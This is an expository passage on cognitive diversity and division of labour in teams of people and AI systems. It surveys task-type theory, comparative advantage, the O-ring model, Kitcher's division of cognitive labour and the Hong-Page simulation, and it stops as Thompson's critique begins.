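# Cognitive diversity and division of labour in teams of people and AI systems

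## What it means for a team's skills to be complementary

Team members have complementary skills when their skills differ in ways that are useful for the task, so that one member supplies what another lacks. For example, a physician, a statistician and a programmer might set out to build a diagnostic tool. The physician knows which symptoms and test results matter, and how a missed diagnosis harms a patient. The statistician can tell a real pattern in the records from one that arose by chance in sampling, and the programmer can turn a model into software that a hospital can run. None of them could build the tool alone, and a team of three physicians would probably write a bad program despite knowing a great deal about the disease.

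The argument for mixed teams is that a complex task calls for several abilities and no member has them all, so a mixed team covers more of the task than a homogeneous team, whose members have the same or nearly the same skills and methods. Researchers first applied this argument to people, and now apply it to people working with AI systems and to teams of AI models. It is nearly self-evident for the diagnostic tool, but not for teams in general. *The Diversity Gap*, a paper on when diversity matters for knowledge, reports that quantitative studies sometimes find a benefit but often find none, or even a loss. Whether a mixed team does better depends a lot on how its members' differences are supposed to help.

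### Three routes from difference to performance

Members can do different parts of the work, which is called division of labour. This suits the diagnostic tool, where the physician labels the cases, the statistician fits the model and the programmer builds the interface. It works only if the task can be split into parts and the gain from specialising outweighs the effort of combining them. Because of comparative advantage, dividing the work can be worthwhile even when one person does every part better than the others.

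Members can also take turns improving a single solution. The statistician improves a prototype until statistical methods can't improve it further. The physician then notices that it ignores a drug that distorts the blood test, and the team can make progress again. Members' differences help here if they get stuck in different places and can recognise a colleague's improvement. Lu Hong and Scott Page's well-known result (2004) that diverse groups can outperform groups of the ablest problem-solvers is about this kind of joint search.

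Team members can also judge the same question separately, as when three radiologists read one scan, and an aggregation rule such as voting or averaging then combines their answers. The quality of the combined answer depends on how accurate the members are and how strongly they tend to be wrong on the same cases (their error correlation).

Each route has its own theory, and a team that suits one may fail at another. The programmer's ignorance of medicine does little harm while the programmer writes code, but it can keep a patient from getting the right treatment if the programmer votes on the diagnosis.

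### Which differences count

Cognitive diversity means differences in knowledge, methods or ways of representing a problem. Ability means how well a member performs the task alone. People often confuse the two because "a team with different skills" can describe either a physician and a statistician or a good statistician and a poor one.

Harrison and Klein (2007), in *What's the Difference?*, distinguish these cases using three imaginary teams of eight, all studying how patients experience hospital treatment. The first has a psychologist, an economist, a linguist, a physician and four people from other fields, a difference in kind that they call variety. The second has a renowned professor and seven beginners, a difference in level that they call disparity. In the third, half the members revere interpretive research and half disparage it, a difference in position that they call separation.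 Each team is diverse only with respect to a particular attribute, and one would expect quite different things of the three. Martins, Schilpzand and colleagues (2013), in *A Contingency View of the Effects of Cognitive Diversity on Team Performance*, make a similar distinction between "expertise" diversity (different fields) and "expertness" diversity (different levels of mastery). The review *Cognitive and Neurodiversity in Groups* (2024) associates differences in kind chiefly with gains in how groups work, and differences in level with losses. The argument about complementary skills concerns variety, because a beginner who knows a subset of what the professor knows adds labour but no skill that the team lacked.

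Demographic diversity, meaning differences in attributes such as age, gender or nationality, is distinct from cognitive diversity and only loosely linked to it. Boudreau (2024), in *The Grammar of Diverse Knowledge Combination in Teams*, notes that demographic traits may accompany differences in information, rules of thumb and mental models. But three statisticians from three continents who learned the same methods from the same textbooks may approach a dataset identically.

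Demographic and cognitive diversity also lead to different predictions. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) describes two accounts of how diversity affects teams. In the first, members who differ bring a wider range of tools, explore more possible solutions and make errors that partly cancel when the team pools its estimates. In the second, which comes from social identity theory, people favour those they see as their own kind, so a diverse team communicates worse and quarrels more. Wallrich and colleagues expect demographic differences to provoke such divisions more readily and cognitive differences to add to the team's resources more directly. However, shared values can also produce cliques, and different life experience can also widen what a team knows.

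Readers of this literature need to check what each study measured. Wallrich and colleagues count personality and education level as cognitive diversity, but classify professional function separately, as job-related diversity. Under that coding, the difference between the physician and the programmer is largely job-related, although what matters for the tool is what each of them knows. The review *Cognitive Diversity in Teams* argues that definitions vary so much that they limit comparison between results.

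### What the task asks of the team

Which team is best depends on how the task turns individual contributions into a result. The social psychologist Ivan Steiner published the standard classification of tasks on this basis in 1972. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, explain it in terms of a team's potential, which is the performance its members would reach if they combined their individual contributions perfectly.

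On an additive task, a team's potential is the sum of what its members do. The usual example is pulling a weight. Brainstorming is also additive, but an idea that two people have counts only once, so members who think differently add more to the total.

On a disjunctive task, such as solving a puzzle, the team must settle on one answer, and it can do at most as well as its best member. Suppose each member has a 50% chance of finding the solution and their chances are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 75% with two members and 87.5% with three, and adding a twenty-first member raises it by less than one in a million. If the members think so alike that they all fail on the same problems, the chance stays at 50% no matter how many join.

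A conjunctive task requires every member to succeed. A roped party of climbers moves at the speed of its slowest member. If each of three climbers has an independent 50% chance of passing an overhang, the party's chance is 12.5%, and adding more climbers lowers it further.

Steiner also distinguished divisible tasks, whose parts can go to different members, from unitary tasks, which can't be split up this way. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives painting a house as an example of a divisible task and moving a piano as an example of a unitary one, where specialising helps less because everyone has to lift at once.

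Which team is better depends on the type of task. Suppose one team's members score 9, 3 and 3 when working alone, and another team's three members each score 5. On an additive task, where the scores are summed, the teams tie at 15. The uneven team wins 9 to 5 on a disjunctive task, where only the best score counts, but loses 3 to 5 on a conjunctive task, where only the worst score counts.

Now suppose the task has three parts, as the diagnostic tool does, and the weakest part sets the quality of the whole. Three generalists who score 5 on every part will build a tool of quality 5. Three specialists, each scoring 9 on a different part and 3 on the other two, would each build a tool of quality 3 alone, but they can reach 9 if each takes the part they do best. The specialists make a much better team, even though each is worse than a generalist at the whole task. If the task can't be divided,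 the generalists do better.

These types are simplifications, and most real projects mix them. Broad categories are also of limited use in predicting how well groups perform. *The Task Space*, which attempts to place 102 laboratory tasks on 24 dimensions instead of sorting them into types, describes an experiment in which groups beat their best individual at constructing words but not at writing advertisements. An influential classification by the psychologist Joseph McGrath puts both tasks under the same heading, generating ideas.

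### Process loss and coordination cost

Potential is a ceiling that teams often miss. The shortfall between what members could achieve with perfect cooperation and what they do achieve is process loss. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck give the accounting as

actual performance = potential performance − process losses + process gains,

where a gain arises if, for instance, a colleague's remark prompts an idea that a member would never have had alone.

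Losses can occur when people make less effort because nobody can see what each contributes, or when they lose their train of thought while waiting to speak. A team may also pick the wrong answer when someone has offered the right one. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck recount a 1954 study by Torrance in which three-person US Air Force crews solved a problem together. When the pilot had the right solution before the discussion, about one crew in ten failed to adopt it. When the gunner, who ranked lowest, had it, a third failed. Rank therefore affected whether crews used knowledge they already had. This is a problem for a team of specialists, because the member with the missing knowledge may well be the one the others are least inclined to listen to.

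Coordination cost is a narrower concept than process loss and covers the time and effort that members spend communicating, scheduling and combining their work. Even a team that cooperates perfectly well can't avoid all of it. Specialists may spend more time and effort on coordination, because a physician has to explain to a programmer things that another physician would take for granted.

Coordination is hardest on complex tasks. A task is more complex the more parts it has and the more those parts depend on one another. Wood's *Task complexity* distinguishes three kinds of complexity: component complexity (how many distinct acts and pieces of information the task involves), coordinative complexity (how the acts must fit together) and dynamic complexity (how much these demands change as the work goes on). Stuffing a thousand envelopes has many parts, but they barely depend on one another.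 In the diagnostic tool, by contrast, a change in which patients the physician includes can invalidate the statistician's model, and a new model can force the programmer to rewrite the software.

Interdependence therefore gives a team more to gain from several minds but also more to coordinate, and theory alone does not settle which effect is larger. Experimenters have studied this balance with a puzzle in which people assign students to rooms. Each student is worth a different number of points in each room, and the assignments must follow rules. In an example from the University of Pennsylvania's *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform...*, two particular students may not share a room or have adjacent ones. Adding students, rooms and rules makes the puzzle more complex without changing the kind of task. *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq,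 Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) found that groups were more efficient than the most efficient individual on complex versions but not on simple ones. *Better together?* (Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues, 2026) adapted the puzzle and found that collaboration helped on the simple version and hurt on the complex one. Its participants could see and hear each other, while those in the 2021 experiment exchanged only text messages, which may have made coordination easier in the earlier study. But the 2026 study had only seven groups working on the complex version, too few to overturn the earlier result.

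### Better than whom?

Suppose three people working alone would score 50, 60 and 85, and together they score 70. The team beats its members' average score of 65 but falls well short of its best member. Much confusion about teams comes from treating a team that beats its members' average as if it had beaten its best member. From here on, synergy means that a team does better than its best member would alone.

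A team can easily outperform its average member, since it need only give somewhat more weight to its better members or let members' errors cancel out. Outperforming its best member is harder. *The Task Space* reports an experiment in which 1,231 people worked on 20 tasks at three levels of complexity, alone or in groups of three or six. It compared each group with a "nominal group" of the same number of people who had worked separately. Groups outperformed a randomly chosen member of the nominal group in 93% of conditions and its best member in 26%.

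Whether to compare a team with its average member or its best member depends on the purpose. If nobody can tell beforehand who is best, an employer hiring one person is roughly choosing a member at random, so a team that reliably beats the average member has some value. Comparing a team with its best member is also slightly unfair to the team, because researchers identify that member after seeing the scores, which good luck may have raised. But if a team has a known expert, it makes more sense to ask whether the others improve on the expert's work, and a comparison with the average member cannot show that.

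"Best member" can mean the member with the best overall score or whichever member does best on each question. Suppose two members each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. If they fail on the same 30, the team can't score above 70 by choosing between their answers. If they fail on different questions, at least one of them is always right, and a team that always knew whom to believe would score 100. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) study teams of AI models in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*. On their technical benchmarks, they define the expert question by question, which sets a higher standard than the best model's overall score. They express a team's shortfall as a fraction of the expert's performance. In the example of the team that scored 70 when its best member would have scored 85, the shortfall is 15/85, or about 18%.

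The same distinction has different names when people work with AI. Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone, whether or not the pair beats the AI alone. Synergy requires the pair to beat the better of the two. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) state this second condition formally as a requirement that the pair's error be lower than either member's error alone. They add that the test doesn't measure how large the improvement is or how much time and attention it takes, and that a poor judge and a poor AI system can pass it by performing less poorly together than either does alone.

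### How studies express a gain

Experiments measure performance in points, minutes, errors or ratings, so comparing them requires a common scale, such as Hedges' g. This effect size is the difference between two group means in units of standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. For example, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports an average g of 0.53 for people with AI against people alone, and −0.35 against the better of people alone and AI alone. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.53 means that the average performer with AI does better than about 70% of those without it.

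Studies of existing workplaces usually report a correlation instead, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities, such as a team's diversity and its sales, follow a straight-line relationship. A correlation of 0.1 corresponds to 1% of the variation in performance, and Wallrich and colleagues treat anything smaller as insubstantial. Correlation does not establish the direction of cause, since successful teams may find it easier to recruit people with unusual skills.

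A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Vaccaro and colleagues use the random-effects version, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study, as one would expect when the studies cover different tasks and people. An average near zero can then result from gains on some tasks and losses on others, so meta-analysts also look for moderators, which are features such as task type or complexity that are associated with larger or smaller effects.

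## The theory of dividing work among specialists

Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a pin factory in which ten workers divided about eighteen steps among themselves and together made some 48,000 pins a day. Smith doubted that any of them could have made twenty a day alone. He argued that people who specialize get quicker at the job they repeat, lose no time switching between jobs, and are well placed to invent a machine for their job. Workers who start out alike can still make these gains, and they become different by doing different work.

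David Ricardo's 1817 argument starts from existing differences between producers. In his example, Portugal needs fewer workers than England to make either wine or cloth, yet both countries gain if Portugal concentrates on wine and England on cloth. The gain depends on how much of one good each country gives up to make the other. Ricardo was writing about trade, but the same arithmetic applies to two colleagues.

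### Comparative advantage in a team of two

Suppose a firm sells a product that consists of one data analysis and one written report. In a day, A can do six analyses or three reports, and B can do two analyses or two reports, so A is faster at both. If each works alone, A spends a third of the day on analyses and the rest on reports, and finishes two products. B spends half the day on each task and finishes one, which brings the total to three.

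If B writes reports all day, B finishes two. A spends five ninths of the day on analyses and the rest on reports, and together they finish 3.33 products a day on average. Output rises by 11%, although neither works any faster, because A gives up two analyses for every report and B gives up only one. B therefore has the comparative advantage in reports, even though A writes them faster.

The benefit of cooperating depends on who does which job. If B does analyses all day instead, the pair finishes only 2.67 products, fewer than if they had never cooperated. Giving each job to whoever does it best produces even less, because A would get both jobs and B would sit idle.

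The workers' relative abilities also have to differ for specialising to help. If B is replaced by a uniformly slower version of A, who can do four analyses or two reports a day, both workers give up two analyses for each report. The slower colleague's labour adds to output, but the pair makes 3.33 products a day whether or not they divide the work.

### Coordination cost as the limit to specialisation

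So far we have assumed that A and B spend no time coordinating. If explaining, asking and checking take up 10% of each one's day, their output falls to 90% of 3.33, or three products, the same as when they worked separately. If coordination takes longer than that, they should go back to working separately.

Smith thought that the size of the market was what mainly limited specialisation, since a village with few customers can't support a specialist in anything narrow. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, a paper first published in 1992, argue that in modern economies the cost of combining specialists is more often the limit. In their model a job consists of very many tasks, all of them necessary. Identical workers divide the tasks equally, so each member of a team of n takes on 1/n of them and can spend n times as long learning and doing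 each. In their main example this gives

net output per member = K × n^θ − C(n),

where K rises with general knowledge, θ measures how strongly time spent learning a task raises productivity at it, and C(n) is the coordination cost per member, which grows with the team. The best team size is the one at which a further member would add as much to this cost as to output.

For example, suppose K is 1, θ is 0.5, and each member loses 0.1 units of output to coordination for every colleague. A person working alone produces 1. In a team of 25, each member produces 5 before coordination losses and 2.6 after them, the most for any team size. In a team of 100, each member produces 10 but loses 9.9 of it to coordination. If the loss per colleague doubles, the best team size drops from 25 to 6. If K doubles instead, the best size rises to 100, which illustrates Becker and Murphy's other main claim, that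 growing knowledge makes finer specialisation worthwhile.

Coordination costs, broadly defined, include several problems of working in teams. Members who receive a smaller share of the output have more reason to shirk, and a member whose part is indispensable can hold out for better terms. Misleading information and breakdowns between one part of the work and the next also become more likely as the number of specialists grows. Trust and enforceable contracts reduce these costs.

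Becker and Murphy give the example of paediatricians, most of whom don't specialise in a single childhood disease, although they would know more about that disease if they did. Parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, and would have to go from one specialist to the next. Narrower specialists exist for liver disease and cancer, where the extra knowledge is worth the trouble. Becker and Murphy also report that probably no more than 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, against over 75% of American physicians in recent years. They attribute such changes largely to the growth of knowledge. But cities and markets grew over the same period, so the figures fit Smith's explanation about as well. Becker and Murphy also don't measure coordination costs directly.

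They deliberately assume that workers are identical. They accept that people differ by nature but consider the differences that specialisation produces far more important. If they are right, a firm can make a team cognitively diverse by dividing the work, without having to find people who already think differently.

### What a new member has to bring

If coordination is costly, a new member has to contribute enough to outweigh the cost. In *Globalization and the Market for Teammates*, Lazear (1998) asks why global firms exist, given that combining people with different languages, legal systems and cultures creates costs that a firm with a uniform workforce would avoid. He argues that the gains can be large enough when members' skills are disjoint (they don't overlap) and relevant to the task, provided that the members can communicate.

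Suppose a project requires ten pieces of knowledge and the team has seven. One candidate knows eight of the ten, but the team already has seven of those eight. Another knows only the three that the team lacks. The second candidate is the better choice, even though they would be much weaker working alone. A third candidate who knows fifty things the project doesn't need adds nothing, however different they are from everyone else.

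Lazear's conditions can conflict, because people who share less knowledge usually find it harder to explain things to one another. Some overlap may therefore be worth the extra training. Becker and Murphy point to economists who take law degrees and lawyers who take economics degrees, which lowers the cost of work that needs both subjects. Joint training is rarer in health economics, where the second degree would be in medicine and take much longer. Language can also be a barrier. *Team Production in International Labor Markets* (Lyons, 2017) reports a field experiment in which working in teams improved results among people from the same country but worsened them in nationally diverse teams, which seemed to have difficulty communicating.

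Even when nobody shirks or bargains, communication raises the problem of who should know what and who should decide what. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner study this problem in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), where they define a team as a group whose members share one goal but hold different information.

For example, two partners in a repair workshop take calls from different districts. Each receives one job offer a day, which pays either 20 or 40 with equal probability. The first job they accept costs them 10, and the second costs 30 because it requires overtime. If the partners talk before accepting, they take both jobs when both pay 40 and otherwise only the better one, earning 27.5 a day on average. If they don't talk, their best option is to follow a rule agreed in advance, such as accepting only offers of 40, which earns them 25 a day on average. Talking is therefore worthwhile only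 if it costs less than 2.5 a day.

If the second job also cost only 10, each partner should accept every offer regardless of what the other had heard, and talking would gain them nothing. Information is worth passing on only if it could change what a colleague does. In the team building a diagnostic tool, the physician has to tell the statistician which patients are missing from the records, but does not need to teach the programmer the biology of the disease.

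Teams with the right mix of information may also fail to form. Kambhampati, Segura-Rodriguez and Shao (2022), in *Why Informationally Diverse Teams Need Not Form, Even When Efficient*, model research organisations that let workers choose their own teammates. One source of inefficiency is that some workers form a diverse team that suits them but leaves the rest with only similar people to team up with, so the organisation has too few diverse teams.

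### The O-ring model and differences in level

Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) gives a reason for putting similar people together. The name comes from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer gives each worker a reliability between 0 and 1, which is the average share of the product's value that remains after that worker does a task. The product's value is proportional to all the reliabilities multiplied together, so one bad worker lowers the value of everyone else's work, and two mediocre chefs can't replace one good chef.

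Suppose four workers with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 form two teams of two. If workers of equal reliability are paired, the teams produce 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a total of 1.06. If each team has one good and one poor worker, each produces 0.45, a total of 0.90. The difference of 0.16 is the square of the gap between 0.9 and 0.5, so sorting by level produces more whenever there is a gap. A good worker is worth more next to another good worker, because a mistake there would destroy more value. Firms that already have reliable staff will therefore bid the most for the next reliable worker, and in Kremer's model the labour market sorts people by level without anyone planning it.

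The effect grows with the number of tasks. A product made by ten workers keeps 90% of its value if each has a reliability of 0.99, but only 35% if each has a reliability of 0.9. Kremer uses this to explain why the most skilled workers make the most complicated products, and why secretaries earn more at investment banks than at retail banks. He admits that each of these facts may have other causes, and bases his case for the model on how many of them it fits.

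The result depends on multiplying the workers' reliabilities. Kremer notes that it reverses if one worker serves as a backup for another, as with two pilots in a cockpit. Suppose that a team succeeds if at least one of its two members does, and that the reliabilities are independent chances of success. Sorting the same four workers by level then gives 0.99 + 0.75 = 1.74 successes on average, and mixing them gives 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.90. Mixing is better by the same 0.16, because a second good pilot adds little to a cockpit that already has one. Sorting makes no difference in the "foolproof" sector that Jones adds to Kremer's economy in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, because two mediocre workers there provide as much effective labour as one excellent worker.

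Kremer's O-ring model favours teams whose members are similar in skill. Those members do different jobs, so the model is not an argument against mixed teams. Kremer mentions that Charlie Parker, who played the saxophone, worked with Dizzy Gillespie, who played the trumpet. Both were among the best in the world.

Because reliabilities are multiplied, a team can also gain when its members are good at different tasks. Consider two workers who each have a reliability of 0.9 on one task and 0.5 on another. If both are good at the same task, one of them has to do the other task badly, and they produce 0.45. If they are good at different tasks, they produce 0.81, although the workers in both teams are equally able overall. When every part of a job has to go right, a team can therefore gain from differences in what its members are good at, but lose from differences in how able they are overall. The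 two effects may cancel out if an employer hires people from many fields and of very uneven competence.

### Dividing researchers among rival methods

In all these examples the team needs every part of the work. Researchers often face a different problem, in which several methods might reach the same goal and one success is enough. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule, an obvious stand-in for DNA. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build toy models. All agree that crystallography offers an individual the better chance, so they all choose it, and they have still not solved the problem.

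For example, suppose that four researchers choose between two methods. If n people work on a method, its probability of success is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5^n) for the first method and 0.4 × (1 − 0.5^n) for the second. Each additional person halves the gap between the method's probability of success and its maximum, so the first person adds the most. These formulas take one of the two forms that Kitcher considers. The table gives the community's chance of success for each split.

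| People on first / second method | First method succeeds | Second method succeeds | At least one succeeds, if independent | One succeeds, if both cannot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 0 | 0.563 | 0 | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| 3 / 1 | 0.525 | 0.200 | 0.620 | 0.725 |
| 2 / 2 | 0.450 | 0.300 | 0.615 | 0.750 |
| 1 / 3 | 0.300 | 0.350 | 0.545 | 0.650 |
| 0 / 4 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

If the methods succeed or fail independently, putting three people on the first and one on the second gives the best chance of success, 62% compared with 56% when all four work on the first. Kitcher keeps the algebra simple by assuming that the two methods can't both succeed, which makes an even split best, at 75%. Under either assumption, sending all four to the better method is a mistake, but they will all go there if each picks the method with the better chance for one person working alone, which is 30% for the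 first and 20% for the second.

Kitcher suggests that selfishness can correct this. Suppose the researchers care only about winning a prize, and everyone on a successful method has an equal chance of it. With all four on the first method, each has a 0.563/4 = 14% chance of the prize. Someone who moves to the second method is alone on it and has a 20% chance. The three who remain then have 17.5% each, and a second mover would get only 15%, so nobody else wants to leave. The group settles with three on the first method and one on the second, which is the best split if the methods are independent and close to the best on Kitcher's assumption.

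Researchers who each choose their own method don't always divide the work well. Kitcher considers methods that make little progress until enough people join. A lone researcher who switches to such a method gains almost nothing, so a large community can stay stuck on one approach even though everyone would benefit if a group moved together. Kitcher suggests that autocratic laboratory directors may help, because they can take their graduate students with them when they switch.

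In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens developed the argument into an explanation of the priority rule, which gives the first person to make a discovery the credit and everyone else little or none. He argues that the rule suits research because a second discovery of the same thing brings society little additional benefit. An alternative scheme would reward researchers for what they add to their own method's chance of success, whether or not the other method also succeeds. Under that scheme the four researchers would split evenly, because a third person on the first method adds 7.5 percentage points and a second person on the second adds 10. But some of those 10 points are worthless, since they cover cases in which the first method succeeds anyway. The priority rule lowers the expected reward for working on the method that is less likely to succeed first, and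 so moves researchers back towards the better one.

Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, object that the models of Kitcher and Strevens assume knowledge scientists don't have, namely how many people are working on each project and how its chances of success depend on that number. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project, each rewarded for how much they added to their project's chances. When the scientists could see what everyone else was doing, most of them rightly chose the harder project, which needed more people. When they could see only about a third of their colleagues, a majority chose the easier one. When they could see fewer than about one in eight, nobody chose the harder one. This happened because scientists who see few colleagues on the easier project overestimate how much they would add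 to its chances.

Giving the simulated scientists different beliefs about how hard the projects were did less damage. As long as those beliefs were right on average, between 1% and 7% of the 500 scientists ended up on the wrong project, or up to 12% when the projects differed more in difficulty. The objection therefore depends mostly on scientists not knowing what others are doing. Muldoon and Weisberg accept that people may well know this in a small field, such as the one that found the structure of DNA. The members of a four-person team certainly do, and their leader can assign them to methods, though the leader still has to guess each method's chances. So the objection weakens the claim that science as a whole organises itself well, but does little to weaken the case for dividing a team among methods.

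Other critics dispute the value of being first. Strevens's argument assumes that the winner contributes everything, but Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, replies that this holds only if the winner's finding can be replicated. Romero cites one project in which about 39% of published psychology findings replicated, and a company that could confirm only 11% of 53 landmark studies in preclinical cancer research. When first reports are this unreliable, a second team that repeats the work contributes a great deal, yet the priority rule gives it almost no reason to try. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, points out that people can't easily change methods after years of training in one, so training and recruitment may matter more than prizes. Strevens also examines how the priority rule can fail to get scientists working on the right things, in *Herding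 and the quest for credit* (2013).

### When one worker is an AI system

The example of A and B assumes that there is only one A, with one day to work. A's time is scarce, so the firm does better by leaving some of the reports to B. If A is an AI system, the firm can run another copy for the price of the computing, and the argument changes.

Each copy of A makes two products a day alone. B, still a person, can write two reports a day, which saves a copy two thirds of a day's work. The firm will therefore pay B up to two thirds of the cost of running a copy for a day, which is $200 if a copy costs $300 and $2 if the cost falls to $3. B could also work alone and make one product a day, but a copy makes that product in half a day, so at the lower cost competition would hold its price to $1.50. B still gains by specialising in reports, as Ricardo's argument implies, but the argument does not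 guarantee that B can live on the income.

The time spent on coordination can cancel even this gain. If the copies together spend more than two thirds of a day briefing B and checking the reports, the firm does better without B, whatever it pays B.

The debate about whether comparative advantage will keep a place for people therefore depends largely on whether computing stays scarce. The economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2024 that it will, because there will always be more uses for AI than computing to run it. He reasoned that using AI for work a person could do would then mean giving up something more valuable. In the example, if the firm can't get more copies at any price, B's reports add 1.33 products a day, which is more than B could make alone. The economist Pascual Restrepo examined the opposite case in 2025, an economy in which computing can do all valuable work and keeps growing.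 People may still have jobs in such an economy, but their wages converge on the cost of the computing that would replace them, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

The outlook for people is better if AI can't do part of the work. Suppose the copies can do analyses but can't write reports. Output is then limited to B's two reports a day, extra copies are useless, and B's time is the most valuable thing the firm has. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the economic research, describes the same contrast in terms of how easily machines can replace labour. Self-checkout machines replace cashiers, so even small improvements to them can shift a lot of work away from people, whereas a better autopilot makes a pilot more valuable. The review cites a growth model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) in which wages can rise indefinitely if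 automation advances slowly enough through ever more complex tasks, but collapse once machines can do everything that people can.

Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb applied Kremer's multiplication to automation in a 2026 paper. They argue that when AI takes over some tasks, a worker can spend more time on the rest and do them better. Suppose a worker who divides the day between two tasks reaches a quality of 0.6 on each. The qualities multiply, so the product is worth 0.36. An AI system then takes over one task, also at 0.6, and the worker's full attention raises the other to 0.9. The product is now worth 0.54, although the AI is no better at its task than the worker was. The worker's income can rise as a result, as long as some task is left for the worker to do.

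These results apply to economies that have finished adjusting. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticise most of the theory for comparing economies before and after a technological change and leaving out the unemployment and retraining in between. A worker whose comparative advantage moves from doing analyses to writing reports may need years to learn to write them well.

A team made up only of identical copies of an AI system can't gain from comparative advantage, because each copy gives up the same number of analyses for every report it writes. The workers described by Smith and by Becker and Murphy also start out identical, but they become specialists through practice. Copies that don't learn from their work can't specialise this way, although they can still work in parallel. Someone has to give them different training, tools or information to make them differ in ways that are useful for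 the task.

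## The theory of joint search and the claim that diversity beats ability

A team can divide its work only if someone knows what the parts are. If nobody knows what a good solution looks like, the members can search for one together. *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004) presents the best-known model of this kind of search. In the model, a team of randomly chosen problem-solvers did better than a team of the best individual problem-solvers, which Hong and Page summed up as "diversity trumps ability". They supported the claim with a computer simulation and a theorem, which have different strengths and weaknesses.

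### The simulation

The problem is a ring of 2,000 points. Each point stands for a possible solution and has a random value between 1 and 100, which is how good that solution is. A solver consists of three different step sizes between 1 and 12 in a fixed order, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers. A solver checks the point that its first step would reach and moves there if the value is higher. It then does the same with its second and third steps, returns to the first, and stops when none of the three leads to a higher value.

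Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity and Democracy*, give the example of a solver with steps 3, 8 and 2 that starts at point 1,987. Point 1,990 has a lower value, so the solver stays. Point 1,995 has a higher value, so it moves there. It then tries points 1,997, 1,998 and, past the end of the ring, 3. All three have lower values, so it stops at point 1,995, which has a value of 82.

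A solver's ability is the average value it reaches from all 2,000 starting points. In a team, the first member searches until it gets stuck, the next member carries on from there, and they keep taking turns until no member can improve the solution. The team's score is also an average over all starting points.

In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the simulation on 1,000 random rings. On each ring they compared the nine best solvers with nine solvers drawn at random. The random teams averaged 94.82 and the teams of the best solvers averaged 92.53. The difference is only about 2%, but the random team won in 97.6% of the runs.

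### Why the best solvers resemble one another

On any one ring, some step sizes happen to lead to higher values more often than others, and the highest-scoring solvers are the ones that have these steps. On one ring that Grim and colleagues describe, the nine best solvers all had steps 4 and 12, and together they had only five different steps (2, 4, 5, 6 and 12). When one of them gets stuck, the others can try few steps that it hasn't already tried.

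Nine random solvers have more variety. The chance that none of them has a particular step is (3/4)^9, or about 7.5%, so together they have about eleven of the twelve steps on average. A team stops only at a point at least as high as every point its steps can reach from there. A team with eleven different steps must therefore reach a point at least as high as eleven others, compared with five for a team with five steps. As a result, the random team tends to stop higher up, although its members are individually worse.

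### The theorem and its assumptions

Hong and Page added a theorem to explain the logic behind the simulation. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, lists everything that the theorem needs, including conditions that the original paper doesn't spell out. In words, the assumptions are:

- There is a finite number of possible solutions, and all solvers value them in the same way. Exactly one solution is the best, and no two are equally good.
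- A solver never exchanges a solution for a worse one. Once it has stopped, running it again changes nothing.
- The problem is difficult, in the sense that every solver fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point.
- The solvers are diverse, in the sense that from every solution except the best, at least one of them moves on.
- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.
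- Team members take turns, each starting from the solution that the previous one left, until nobody moves.
- There are unlimited copies of every solver, and every solver has some chance of selection. One team consists of random draws. The other consists of the best solvers from a separate and larger set of random draws, and may contain many copies of the same solver. Both the team and the larger set can be as big as necessary.

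Under these assumptions, with probability one, there are sizes at which the random team outperforms the team of the best.

Romaniega gives a small example with four solutions and three solvers, here called X, Y and Z.

| Solution | Value | X goes to | Y goes to | Z goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

X is the best solver, averaging 0.75 over the four starting points, while Y and Z both average 0.69. But X gets stuck at b, and so would any number of copies of X. If Y joins X, Y moves the solution from b to c, and X then moves it to d. The pair reaches d from every start and averages 1.

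Z is exactly as able as Y but adds nothing to X, because both X and Z get stuck at b. In *Making the Difference*, Page calls a gain like that of X and Y superadditive, meaning that a combination of tools can be more powerful than the tools on their own.

In this example, Y and Z together reach at least c from every start and average 0.81, more than X's 0.75. They therefore outperform X, although Romaniega writes that a team without X can't. So the example supports Hong and Page slightly more than Romaniega allows.

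### Thompson's critique

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the best-known attack on the result, the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that Hong and Page's theorem is false as stated, that the corrected version is trivial, and that their simulation illustrates something other than diversity.

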